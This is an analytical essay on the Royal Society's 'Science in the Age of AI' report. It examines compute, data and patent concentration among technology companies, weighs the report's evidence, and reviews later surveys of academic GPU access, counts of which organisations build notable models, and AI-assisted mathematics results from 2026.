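# Computing power and corporate concentration in the Royal Society's "Science in the age of AI"

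## What the report says about computing power and technology companies

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, published *Science in the Age of AI*, a report on how artificial intelligence is changing scientific research, on 28 May 2024. The project's web page, the Royal Society's *Science in the age of AI* (2024), lists the three questions behind the report: how AI is changing the methods of science, what limits and risks come with the change, and how governments, universities, companies and funders can best respond. Much of the answer concerns who owns the computers, data and models that AI research needs. Large technology companies own a great deal of all three, and according to the report, this matters for whether anyone can trust the results.

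Alison Noble, a professor of biomedical engineering at Oxford who has spent nearly thirty years on the computer analysis of medical images, chaired the working group that produced the report. Two of the group's nine members worked for companies. Paul Beasley was at the German engineering firm Siemens, and a Royal Society slide deck, *Science in the Age of AI* (Chowdhury, 2024), lists Abigail Sellen as a laboratory director at Microsoft Research. The others were the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli, Alistair Nolan of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic body), Rossi Setchi of Cardiff University, and Philip Quinlan and Kelly Vere of the University of Nottingham. All members served as individuals and did not represent their employers.

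The Royal Society's policy staff wanted to study how some disruptive technology was affecting scientists. In a public conversation transcribed as *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), Noble recalled telling them not to come back with AI as their choice. The staff then asked scientists, who named AI.

### Compute, training and running

In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run systems. People measure it in chips, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. They suit AI because they do thousands of simple multiplications at once.

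Training a model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Running a model, or inference, means processing a new input without changing the parameters. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* plans for both.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every fragment of training text, and running takes two per parameter for every fragment the model processes or generates. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to occupy a thousand GPUs for six months if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Generating a thousand-fragment answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, some 45 billion times fewer. A university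 group may well be able to run a model that it could not train.

A model's owner decides whether a research group can run the model on its own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer has published the trained parameters. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the parameters, training data or design private, and outsiders typically use the model through the owner's service.

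(Plenty of scientific AI is nowhere near this size. A network that outlines an organ in a scan may need only one GPU. The worry about compute is mostly a worry about the large end.)

### Why access bears on reliability

The working group's argument starts from the premise that AI science depends on physical computers, which somebody has to buy and power, and on human labour to collect, clean and label the data. The Royal Society notes in the executive summary that telescopes and satellites produce petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, of data. A laptop can't process that much, so a researcher without enough computing power can't use the data, even if they are free.

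Chapter two, on research integrity, extends the argument from fairness to truth. Scientists trust a result partly because other scientists can repeat it, and a researcher without enough compute cannot repeat results from a large model. If only a few laboratories can run the check, confidence in their claims rests largely on trust in the laboratories themselves. Unequal access therefore also harms people who never wanted to train a model, because they read and build on findings that nobody independent has tested. Noble made the same point in the press release, the Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024). She compared an AI system to a scientific peer who offers valuable insights, but added that "you would expect to be able to verify them yourself".

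This seems right, but computing power is only one of several obstacles, and the executive summary does not rank them. It lists poor documentation, limited access to code, data and computing power, and the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its conclusions. A researcher with a thousand GPUs still can't check the work if the model's owner has published neither the parameters nor the training data.

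Peer review practices are another obstacle. Noble wrote in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that peer reviewers do not rerun the models in the papers they judge. They trust each paper's description of its method, and surprisingly few journals or conferences insist on rigorous evaluation. Most ask for a model's accuracy and sometimes for an explanation of its outputs. Giving every reviewer free computing power would not change this unless editors also changed what they ask for.

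A more serious gap is that the report does not cover the provision of high-performance computing, meaning the supercomputers and large clusters that run heavy AI work. The working group says so in the executive summary. The report explains why compute matters, but not how much of it universities have, how long they queue for it or which fields go without. Two related topics appear only as questions for future research: how scientists can make the best use of mixed computing hardware, and what keeps underrepresented communities from equal access to AI.

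The press release calls for investment in "CERN-style" AI infrastructure, named after the European physics laboratory whose member countries share machines that few could afford alone. But the working group did not examine the current supply of the infrastructure it wants to expand. The recommendation may still be a good one, though measurements of the shortage have to come from other sources.

### Data, which may be the harder problem

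Dayan, speaking for the group in the press release, compared AI to the microscope. As with the microscope, cost, availability and skills can all hold back a new method, so somebody has to ask what access machine learning requires. Many scientists need access to data before they need chips. Noble's essay describes getting approval to share and use data as one of the greatest barriers in AI-based science today.

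Hospitals hold records that privacy law protects, and a collaboration between Europe and the United States may have to satisfy two sets of rules. Companies hold data they would rather not share. The working group sees a role for data institutions, organisations that look after data on behalf of others and decide who may use it and on what terms. A well-known example is UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic information on half a million volunteers.

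Access to data can depend on access to compute. Medical researchers used to send each other copies of a dataset under an agreement. Noble writes that the data increasingly stay where they are, and in one version of this arrangement, outside researchers must analyse them inside a secure computing environment. The operators charge for data access and compute to cover the costs of running it. These fees favour industry and other well-funded groups, and many early-career researchers cannot pay them. They also cannot use cheaper GPUs elsewhere, because the data must stay inside the environment.

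The other way to avoid the problem is federated learning. A central system sends a copy of a model to each hospital, which trains the copy on its own records. The hospital sends back only the changed parameters for the central system to combine, so patient records never leave the hospital. But every hospital then needs computers that can train a model. Noble gives this as one reason researchers have made little real use of the method so far, with COVID-19 analysis an exception.

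### Four worries about companies

Chapter four covers the private sector and sets out four challenges. The broadest is control by a few large companies, which own much of the infrastructure, hold much of the data and employ many of the skilled people. The working group calls this centralisation, though others call it concentration. Drawing on patent filings, the executive summary names Alphabet (Google's parent company), Siemens, IBM and Samsung as firms with considerable influence across science and engineering.

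The working group worries particularly about academics leaving for industry. That loss is probably the hardest to reverse. A government with enough money can buy chips in a year or two, but when a professor leaves, a university loses the doctoral students they would have trained over a decade, and the public loses someone who could have examined the companies' work from outside. The three kinds of control might also reinforce each other, with compute attracting researchers, who build products that bring in data and the revenue to pay for more compute.

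Another concern in the report is that researchers depend on what the companies make. If a chemist builds a study on a proprietary model and the company later updates or retires it, nobody can repeat the study, not even the chemist. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, create a less obvious dependence. Researchers tend to work on whatever the tests in their field measure, so a company that writes the tests has some influence over what academics try to improve.

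Private data are also hard to reconcile with open science, the practice of making data, code, methods and results available for others to check and reuse. The working group gives the example of social media firms that closed off data researchers had been using. Twitter, now X, for instance, ended free access to its data feed in 2023. The example shows what can happen to research when a company owns the data it depends on, but it is less relevant to fields like astronomy or climate science, where public bodies collect much of the data.

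Some research groups outside companies are secretive too. Noble writes that principles for making data easy to find and reuse are hardest to follow in disciplines made up of separate groups, whose datasets are assets and give them a competitive edge. She leaves open whether AI will lead such groups to collaborate rather than compete.

The last challenge is that companies judge the safety of their own models. Chapter four cites the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. The case illustrates a conflict of interest, because the people best placed to find a fault in a model may work for the company that sells it, but one case cannot establish how companies in general treat inconvenient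 research.

Commercial pressure can have a similar effect without anyone suppressing anything. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in the 2026 conversation that he would like more time to understand AI systems rigorously, and that scientific understanding of them lags behind their performance. He put this down to "the nature of market forces".

### How far the criticism goes

The working group calls industry's influence on AI for science "not extraordinary" and sees benefits in collaboration between companies and universities. Its criticism is therefore narrower than a list of four challenges might suggest. It objects to particular things that companies control and keep closed, and hardly at all to their involvement in science.

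AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example in the companies' favor. DeepMind put its predictions for some 200 million proteins into a database, and by Hassabis's count more than 3 million researchers in 190 countries have used it. Hardly any of them can have needed a supercomputer. One firm did the computing and a very large number of biologists benefited, which is roughly the opposite of what one would fear from concentration.

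It also shows a weakness in the argument about reliability. A biologist who doubts a predicted structure can determine the actual structure by experiment, without retraining the model or getting DeepMind's permission. The working group's argument is much stronger where predictions can't be quickly checked against observations. Nobody can yet measure the climate of 2080, so anyone who doubts an AI projection of it has to examine the model, which requires the compute, the code and the data.

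AlphaFold's users had no say in which problem DeepMind took on. Whether that matters depends on how often a company's interests match a science's needs. They matched for protein structure, but there is less reason to expect them to match for a rare disease with few patients or a crop that only poor farmers grow.

### What Noble has said under her own name

The warning about centralisation comes from the group, and Noble herself has written rather little about the power of companies. In the press release, she said that ensuring "AI systems are as open as possible is a vital step" if AI is to benefit science and society. Her 2026 essay discusses data, reproducibility and critical thinking far more than compute, which comes up mainly in the passages on fees and federated learning. She even suggests that academia could learn from the private sector how to run large mixed teams of computer scientists,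 computing engineers, data managers and domain experts, and she expects partnerships between public and private bodies to become more common.

Noble spoke about access again on 26 May 2026, at a public event in London with Hassabis and the biologist Paul Nurse. The Nobel Prize's page for the event, *The Future of Science With AI* (2026), lists the proprietary nature of AI tools and access to resources among the topics. Asked which of the report's themes had lasted, Noble named access to compute first and said there had been some progress on this in the UK. She did not think the Royal Society planned another report of the same size.

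She said she had heard concern at an AI summit in India that developers build large language models on Western data, and that these models serve Indian languages poorly. In her view, the real barriers to science across borders are things like access to data and being able to share information.

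## The evidence the report gathered: interviews, workshops, history and patents

The working group drew on interviews, workshops, a commissioned history, a commissioned patent study and published investment figures. The interviews, workshops and history explain fairly well how dependence on companies could harm science. The numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because several measure something other than control of AI.

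### Interviews and workshops

The Royal Society carried out more than thirty interviews between August 2022 and June 2023. It also held roundtables, four according to the report and five according to Chowdhury, who presented the project in October 2024. In October 2023 it ran a workshop with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of UK AI policy. The four challenges about the private sector came out of that workshop.

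Interviews are a good way to find problems but a poor way to measure how common they are. If one scientist in ten couldn't get enough computing power, thirty interviews with randomly chosen scientists would have about a 96% chance of including at least one who complained of it. If nine in ten had the problem, the chance would be practically 100%, so the report could list the concern in either case. Counting the complaints would help a little, but thirty random interviews leave a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points in each direction. The Royal Society presumably didn't choose people at random anyway, since it needed people who knew something about AI in research.

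OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a third of the way through the interviews. An interviewee who talked about the power of industry in August 2022 may have had different companies in mind from one who talked about it in June 2023.

Workshops have the further problem that participants hear each other, so a worry that one person expresses well can spread to the whole group. Some participants also have a stake in the answer, since academics gain from public spending on academic computing and the ministry would have to fund it. The four challenges may all be real, and people who use companies' tools every day are well placed to notice them. But a funder can't tell from a list made this way whether the loss of academics to industry is a bigger problem than closed data.

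### The source for unequal access

The working group cites a 2022 review to support the claim that researchers have unequal access to AI infrastructure. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the consultancy Technopolis carried out the review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. Technopolis Group's *Review of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* (2023) gives the publication date as April 2023. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *So you want to build a world leading AI leading economy*, the reviewers counted data storage, shared code and human skills as infrastructure, along with large computing facilities.

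The reviewers combined interviews with an online survey. CEDA, an environmental data archive, posted one invitation, *Your current and future needs for AI* (2022), inviting researchers in universities and companies who were developing or applying AI, or who already used publicly funded infrastructure and were interested in taking up AI soon. The Software Sustainability Institute's call, *Survey* (2022), said the purpose was to find out what the UK's AI community would need in future.

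Respondents therefore chose themselves, and people waiting in a queue for computing time have more reason to fill in a survey than people whose jobs run on time, which would exaggerate the shortage. For a claim about inequality, the more serious bias probably runs the other way, because the survey missed some of the people whom unequal access hurts most. An ecologist who had never tried AI because they had no access to a cluster, for example, was not eligible to take part.

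The Turing review concluded, according to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, that the UK would not become an AI superpower without substantial investment in infrastructure. This finding is mainly about how much compute the country has, which is a separate question from how evenly it is shared. The 247 researchers and innovators who answered UKRI's *Shaping the Future of UK Large-scale Compute* made a related distinction between poor access to existing machines and a lack of machines powerful enough for the biggest jobs. The Turing review is decent evidence that British researchers needed more infrastructure, but weaker evidence that some get much less than others.

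Technopolis is doing a new study of demand up to 2035 with the consultancy London Economics. techUK's *Call for input* for the study allows one response per organisation or research group. That should stop a large laboratory from counting for more than a small one, though respondents will still decide for themselves whether to take part.

### Penn's history of computing

The project commissioned a review, *Science in the Age of AI: A Historical Review* (2023), from Jonnie Penn, a historian at Cambridge and Harvard. Penn argues that the search for profit has shaped digital computing since its early days, and that it may also shape the research of scientists who come to rely on companies' AI. The United States had two electronic digital computers in operation in 1950, 5,400 in 1960 and 75,000 in 1970. Industry was the main early adopter, and managers hoped the machines would help with scheduling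 and labour unions. Penn cites the historian Devin Kennedy, who traces some of the basic questions of theoretical computer science to these efforts to manage capital.

Decisions about infrastructure also have lasting effects. Penn gives the example of the Millennium bug. Programmers in the 1960s chose how to record dates, and four decades later institutions that had no part in the choice had to deal with the consequences. A university that builds its research around one company's systems could end up similarly stuck. Penn uses the researcher Seda Gürses's term "predatory infrastructure" to describe large technology companies that play up how exceptional AI is in order to sign universities up to pay-as-you-go software. Penn also quotes the AI critic Meredith Whittaker, who thinks universities' dependence on these companies already threatens academic freedom.

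The mechanism is believable, but Penn gives little evidence of how far it has gone. Penn asks whether dependence on privately owned compute makes scientific knowledge worse, but doesn't answer the question or give an example of a study that such dependence spoiled. The review is a brief survey of historical sources and critical literature, so it could hardly have measured how many laboratories depend on which supplier.

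Penn also says little about public computing. Governments paid for many of the fastest computers of the twentieth century, including machines for weapons laboratories and weather forecasting, and scientists did much of their heaviest computing on them. Including this history would arguably strengthen the working group's case, since it shows that scientific computing at the largest scale doesn't have to be commercial.

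Penn's suggestion that AI might not live up to its marketing has aged badly. Penn pointed to the debate in 2023 over whether the answers of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse, but models have improved enormously since then. The argument about dependence still applies if AI works well, because a university would find it much harder to cancel a product that its researchers use every day than one that doesn't work.

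The working group seems to have adopted only some of Penn's views. Its premise that AI depends on physical machines and human labour is close to Penn's. But Penn wanted policymakers to "reject AI's role in the privatization of science" and to make companies prove that their systems meet safety and accuracy requirements before a regulator licenses them. That position is very different from calling industry's influence "not extraordinary". Penn also warned against treating AI as equivalent to the microscope. Dayan made that comparison in the press release six months later, although his point about cost, availability and skills was more modest than the one Penn objected to.

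### The patent study

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Inventions*, Silvestre and Lam (2023) analysed AI patents for the Royal Society on behalf of the consultancy IP Pragmatics. They searched filings from March 2013 onward for terms such as "machine learning" and for the codes that patent offices use to classify inventions. They left out patents on administrative, advertising, commercial, educational and financial uses, which they thought mattered less to science. They grouped filings for the same invention in different countries into a patent family and counted each family once.

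Inventors filed about 62% of the applications first in China, 13.2% in the United States and 0.5% in the UK. About 74% of the applications dated from the last five years of a ten-year period. A constant rate would have given 50%, so patenting had sped up.

Most Chinese applicants never seek protection abroad. Silvestre and Lam quote a law firm's figures, according to which 19% of China's AI patents are protected elsewhere, compared with 53% for the United States and 88% for the UK. They therefore removed the China-only filings before ranking the owners. This was reasonable, but it means the 62% and the ranking describe different sets of patents. Huawei, ranked twentieth, is the only Chinese owner in the top twenty, but this doesn't show that Chinese companies hold few AI patents.

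Siemens leads the ranking with 1,397 filings, followed by IBM with 1,191, Samsung with 976 and Philips with 961. Alphabet is seventh with 824. Bosch, Toyota, General Electric and Canon are also in the top ten. Most of these companies make products such as scanners, cars and electronics and have put AI into them. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, are not in the top twenty.

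How concentrated is ownership? The top twenty hold 13,617 filings between them. In engineering and transport alone, Silvestre and Lam found 45,454 families, again without the China-only ones. If the full set is at least that large, and each filing in the ranking stands for one family, the top twenty own at most about 30% and Siemens about 3%. By the standards of the technology industry this is a rather scattered market. (Search engines and AI chips, where one company has most of the sales, look nothing like it.)

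Universities also rank fairly high. Two Indian universities are in the overall top twenty. In medicine and pharmaceuticals, eight of the top twenty owners are academic, and the University of California is second. Among British organisations, the University of Oxford has 49 filings and DeepMind has 45.

The executive summary credits Alphabet, Siemens, IBM and Samsung with influence, which the patent study measured in a narrow sense. Silvestre and Lam counted how often later patents cite a company's patents, excluding the company's own citations, and compared this with the age of its portfolio. A company can score well on this measure without having any say in what scientists study or which tools they can afford.

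In their study, Silvestre and Lam attribute the rise in patenting partly to storage and processing power for deep learning now being available quickly and at reasonable cost. They cite a 2017 newspaper article about diagnosis in the National Health Service. The claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the project, because if it were right, the Royal Society would have had much less reason to worry about access to compute.

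### AlphaFold and the patent fence

The working group also describes Alphabet as ring-fencing AlphaFold with patents to keep competitors out, which the case study only partly supports. Silvestre and Lam list later filings on protein structure and related problems by Microsoft, Samsung and three smaller firms, all of which cite DeepMind's patents, and they expect more large companies to enter the field. DeepMind's patents may still restrict these competitors, since a company can hold its own patent and need DeepMind's permission to use the invention. But a count of citations can't show that DeepMind has kept anyone out.

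DeepMind could restrict scientists' access to AlphaFold 3 without owning any patents. It withheld the code for six months after publishing AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and when it released the model, the licence limited the trained parameters to non-commercial use. Patents are in some ways more open, because anyone can read them and UK law lets researchers experiment on a patented invention without asking permission.

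The main trouble with using patents to measure control of AI is that a company selling access to a model over the internet can keep its methods secret, while filing a patent would mean publishing them. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), by the patent data firm IFI CLAIMS, reports 27 US patent applications in 2025 by OpenAI and 7 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It lists no AI patents for DeepSeek or xAI, which both build large language models. Samsung, at the top of the worldwide list, filed 2,162. Ranking companies by patents would therefore put OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers of proprietary models, close to the bottom. Lily Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS says that some companies rely more heavily on trade secrets.

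The patent count still has some use, since Google and Microsoft both file many patents and build large models, so for them the two kinds of evidence agree. But the count also lags. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so in May 2023 Silvestre and Lam could see few applications filed after November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. They say their figures for 2021 to 2023 are incomplete. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent applications may be missing for the same reason, though the two companies would need a great many to come close to Samsung.

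### Public and private money

To show how far companies outspend the state, the working group compares £54 million and £50 million in UK public funding with £8 billion from Microsoft and £26.5 billion from Meta. The companies' total is about 330 times the government's.

The gap is real, but these sums cover different kinds of spending. The £54 million appears to be a package of research grants for trustworthy and secure AI that the government announced in June 2023. Microsoft's £8 billion matches the $10 billion that it was then reportedly investing in OpenAI, over several years and partly as computing time. Meta's £26.5 billion is about $33 billion, the top of the company's forecast for all its capital spending in 2023, including the servers that run Facebook and Instagram. The comparison also leaves out most public funding, such as the roughly £900 million that the UK government promised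 for computing in March 2023.

Another of the report's figures suggests a much milder imbalance. It puts the private share of AI investment in the European Union at 67%, which would leave about a third to the public sector. The footnote cites an article about Meta, an odd source for a statistic on the whole EU, so the figure needs a better reference before anyone relies on it.

The report also gives two values for the global AI market, £106.99 billion and £109.718 billion. Both appear to be conversions, at slightly different exchange rates, of the $136.55 billion for 2022 that Silvestre and Lam took from a market research company. The 2.5% difference hardly matters, but three decimal places are too many for such an uncertain number. The size of the market also doesn't show how many companies share it.

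Company spending has grown sharply since 2023. For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Meta's figure is more than four times its 2023 figure, and the two are comparable because both are forecasts of capital spending.

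Penn's review compares Google's "moonshot" projects with NASA's $600 billion, publicly funded moon programme to show how small Google's projects were. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, so the $600 billion figure must have been scaled up to the size of today's economy. The four companies now plan to spend up to $740 billion in a single year. Much of that will pay for computers that serve advertisers, chatbot users and cloud customers, including some universities.

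## Surveys and counts of who has the computing power

Since 2023, three teams have published surveys of how much computing power researchers have. The typical answer, a few GPUs, has hardly changed.

### What researchers report

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey went to the members of the field's main association in July 2021. Of the 312 people who replied, 229 said how many GPUs they had. About 62% of those 229 had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than a hundred each, and together they held 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey.

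The 62% is more reliable than the 86%. Someone at a large company may well have reported a cluster that they share with colleagues, and if two colleagues reported the same cluster, its machines were counted twice. The 86% also depends on only fifteen people. One of them reported 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the total, though without that response the other fourteen would still hold about 80% of the remaining GPUs.

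The survey is only weak evidence that GPUs are concentrated in companies rather than universities. Researchers at large companies reported having more GPUs than academics did, but no two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, and the numbers varied widely within each group. Researchers at small companies had some of the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments. Of all respondents, 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year because they lacked compute.

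*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics in April 2024 about the computing power they could use for a single project. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, most of them doctoral students. They could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Only 10% had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest GPU for data centres, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (renting computers over the internet).

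The 85% is less worrying than it sounds, because a university that rents nothing may be saving money by owning its machines. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s, an older GPU, at under $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. The complaints about the machines universities own are more telling. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41% said their cluster couldn't spread a job over several machines, which limits the size of model they can train.

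The newest survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has similar results. It collected answers from 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. About half of their projects used one to four GPUs. Among papers the team gathered from eight conferences, the median number of GPUs was four, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more than the rest.

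Four GPUs can do much more now than they could in 2021. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 language-processing papers. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median peak speed of a project's GPUs rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025. But Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, which would mean a 4,000-fold increase over five years. The first figure measures speed and the second measures total compute, so they aren't strictly comparable, but longer training runs explain only a small part of the difference. The typical researcher therefore has far more compute than before but is further behind the leaders.

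These studies all cover AI researchers. None covers the chemists, ecologists and others who use AI in their own fields, who were a large part of the Royal Society working group's concern. Some writers don't distinguish between the two groups. According to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025), 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with computing at three out of five or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same 66% among their fifty AI researchers, so their survey looks like the original source. Three out of five is also a fairly neutral score. The 2025 paper also gives 5% as the share of Africa's AI researchers with enough compute for complex tasks. That figure is second-hand too, and Lee and colleagues' survey can't confirm it because nobody in Africa replied.

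Computing power also varies widely between universities. Khandelwal and colleagues report that Swiss universities were due to get 10,000 H100s to share, while one respondent's American liberal arts college had only four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) describes a similar concentration of GPUs at a few Australian institutions. Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 of the most research-intensive American universities. Median spending was $6.1 million in states that a federal programme classes as needing help to compete for research funding, and $14.9 million in other states.

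### Four GPUs against five thousand

Suppose a team wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 7 trillion fragments of text. At six operations per parameter for every fragment, this takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly what OpenAI needed for GPT-3 in 2020. If each GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one GPU would need 7.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or nearly 24 years. Four would need about six years, and 5,000 would finish in under two days.

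The assumed speed is reasonable for an H100. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on various GPUs and extrapolated to full runs. Their times for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 300 billion fragments, scaled up to the larger dataset, imply about four and a half years on four H100s and eleven years on four A100s. Either run would probably take longer than a doctoral student stays. The 5,000 GPUs would also take somewhat longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster lose time exchanging results.

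Both cases total about 208,000 GPU-hours. At, say, $2 an hour, renting that much would cost a little over $400,000, which is a large grant for a university group but a trivial sum for a company that spends more than $100 billion a year on equipment.

A university group can train a small language model from scratch. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 GPUs could train it in 41 days with standard settings and in 18 days with better ones. But training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text would take four GPUs about 125 years, even if they were H100s.

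### Who makes the largest models

Counts of finished models show a much bigger gap than surveys of researchers do. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) analysed about 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter of their period for training compute, the share made by academic laboratories fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

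The Royal Society cites an article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), which found a similar reversal. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* summarises the results. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and the number of AI academics leaving American computer science departments for companies had grown eightfold since 2006. Industry's part in the research literature grew more slowly. At ten leading conferences, the share of papers with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

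The departures of established academics support the working group's worry about losing people better than the hiring of new doctorates does, because that hiring is about as high in engineering.

These figures are now out of date, but the trend has continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and academia alone made one. A year earlier, according to Allen and Taufer, industry's share was nearly 90% and academia made none. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42 of the 2025 models.

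Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as a record result, historical importance or many citations. Setting a record often takes a lot of compute, so the list probably favours companies. It would leave out even a useful small network that helps a hospital find tumours. The 92% is a good measure of who leads in large models, but not of who makes the AI that scientists use.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware that authors reported in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Teams with members from industry had hardware that was on average five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, and about 30% of them had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The number of papers in this comparison is unclear, since a caption gives 2,333 and the methods section gives 519.

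This is compatible with Lee and colleagues finding no significant gap in the same year, because averages depend heavily on a few huge clusters, and many company researchers have about as much compute as an academic. People with thousands of GPUs are unusual even within industry. The evidence therefore fits the common idea of a divide between companies and universities less well than it fits the working group's claim that a few large companies have most of the compute.

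The working group also named limited access to code as an obstacle. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. The problem predates the current models. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that about 81% of purely academic teams published their code and estimated that a purely industrial team would do so about 49% of the time.

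### How much compute good research needs

Academics still write most AI papers. By Stanford HAI's count, they produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies produced 11.5%. Industry produced 19 of the hundred most cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in research on foundation models, where 4,851 papers had senior authors in academia and 1,425 had senior authors in industry. These figures may partly reflect that companies now publish less of their best work.

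Papers that use more computing power are also cited only somewhat more. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from each year between 2020 and 2023 by the power of their GPUs. The top 20% had 84–90% of the total power but only 27–32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average.

Only 38.5% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own answers and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated, often for experiments the paper left out.

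A bigger problem is that citations leave out studies that were never done. Academics choose topics they can afford to study, so their modest use of compute may partly result from a shortage of it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of papers in fields whose abstracts mentioned compute more often. Most of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Brookings reports that Canada's national computing platform could meet only about 20% of academic demand for GPUs in the early 2020s, though applicants who expect to get less than they request have a reason to ask for more than they need.

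Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong that has no parallel in Penn's history of computing for the Royal Society. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP learned to match images with captions, and researchers at first credited much of its success to one part of the training method. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that this was overstated. Such experiments involve training several similar models from scratch, which few universities could afford, so the mistake probably lasted longer. But the people who corrected it worked at Google, which suggests that competing companies can check each other's ideas to some extent.

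### Downloading a model instead of training one

A researcher who can download a good model may not need to train one. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, was the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues collected.

Open-weight models are also close to the best proprietary ones that the public can use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The 93-day figure may slightly understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private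 ones, whose questions developers can't see.

For most scientific work, a model that nobody can change or withdraw is well worth a delay of even ten months. But the company that made the model may not publish the next one, so open weights reduce but don't end researchers' dependence on companies.

Large open-weight models are also hard to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and four A100s hold 320 gigabytes. The typical academic in these surveys would have to borrow a bigger machine or pay a hosting company for each use. Paying per use is affordable for a few thousand questions but can become expensive for a study that needs many millions.

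### Mathematics in 2026

The gap of three or four months is behind models that the public can use, but companies also have models that they keep to themselves. The difference matters even in mathematics, where companies produced several of the biggest results of 2026. Most mathematicians have traditionally needed very little compute, so a shortage of GPUs should have affected them less than almost anyone.

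In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

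Google DeepMind followed in December with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A mathematician elsewhere could not have used that version, even with a thousand GPUs.

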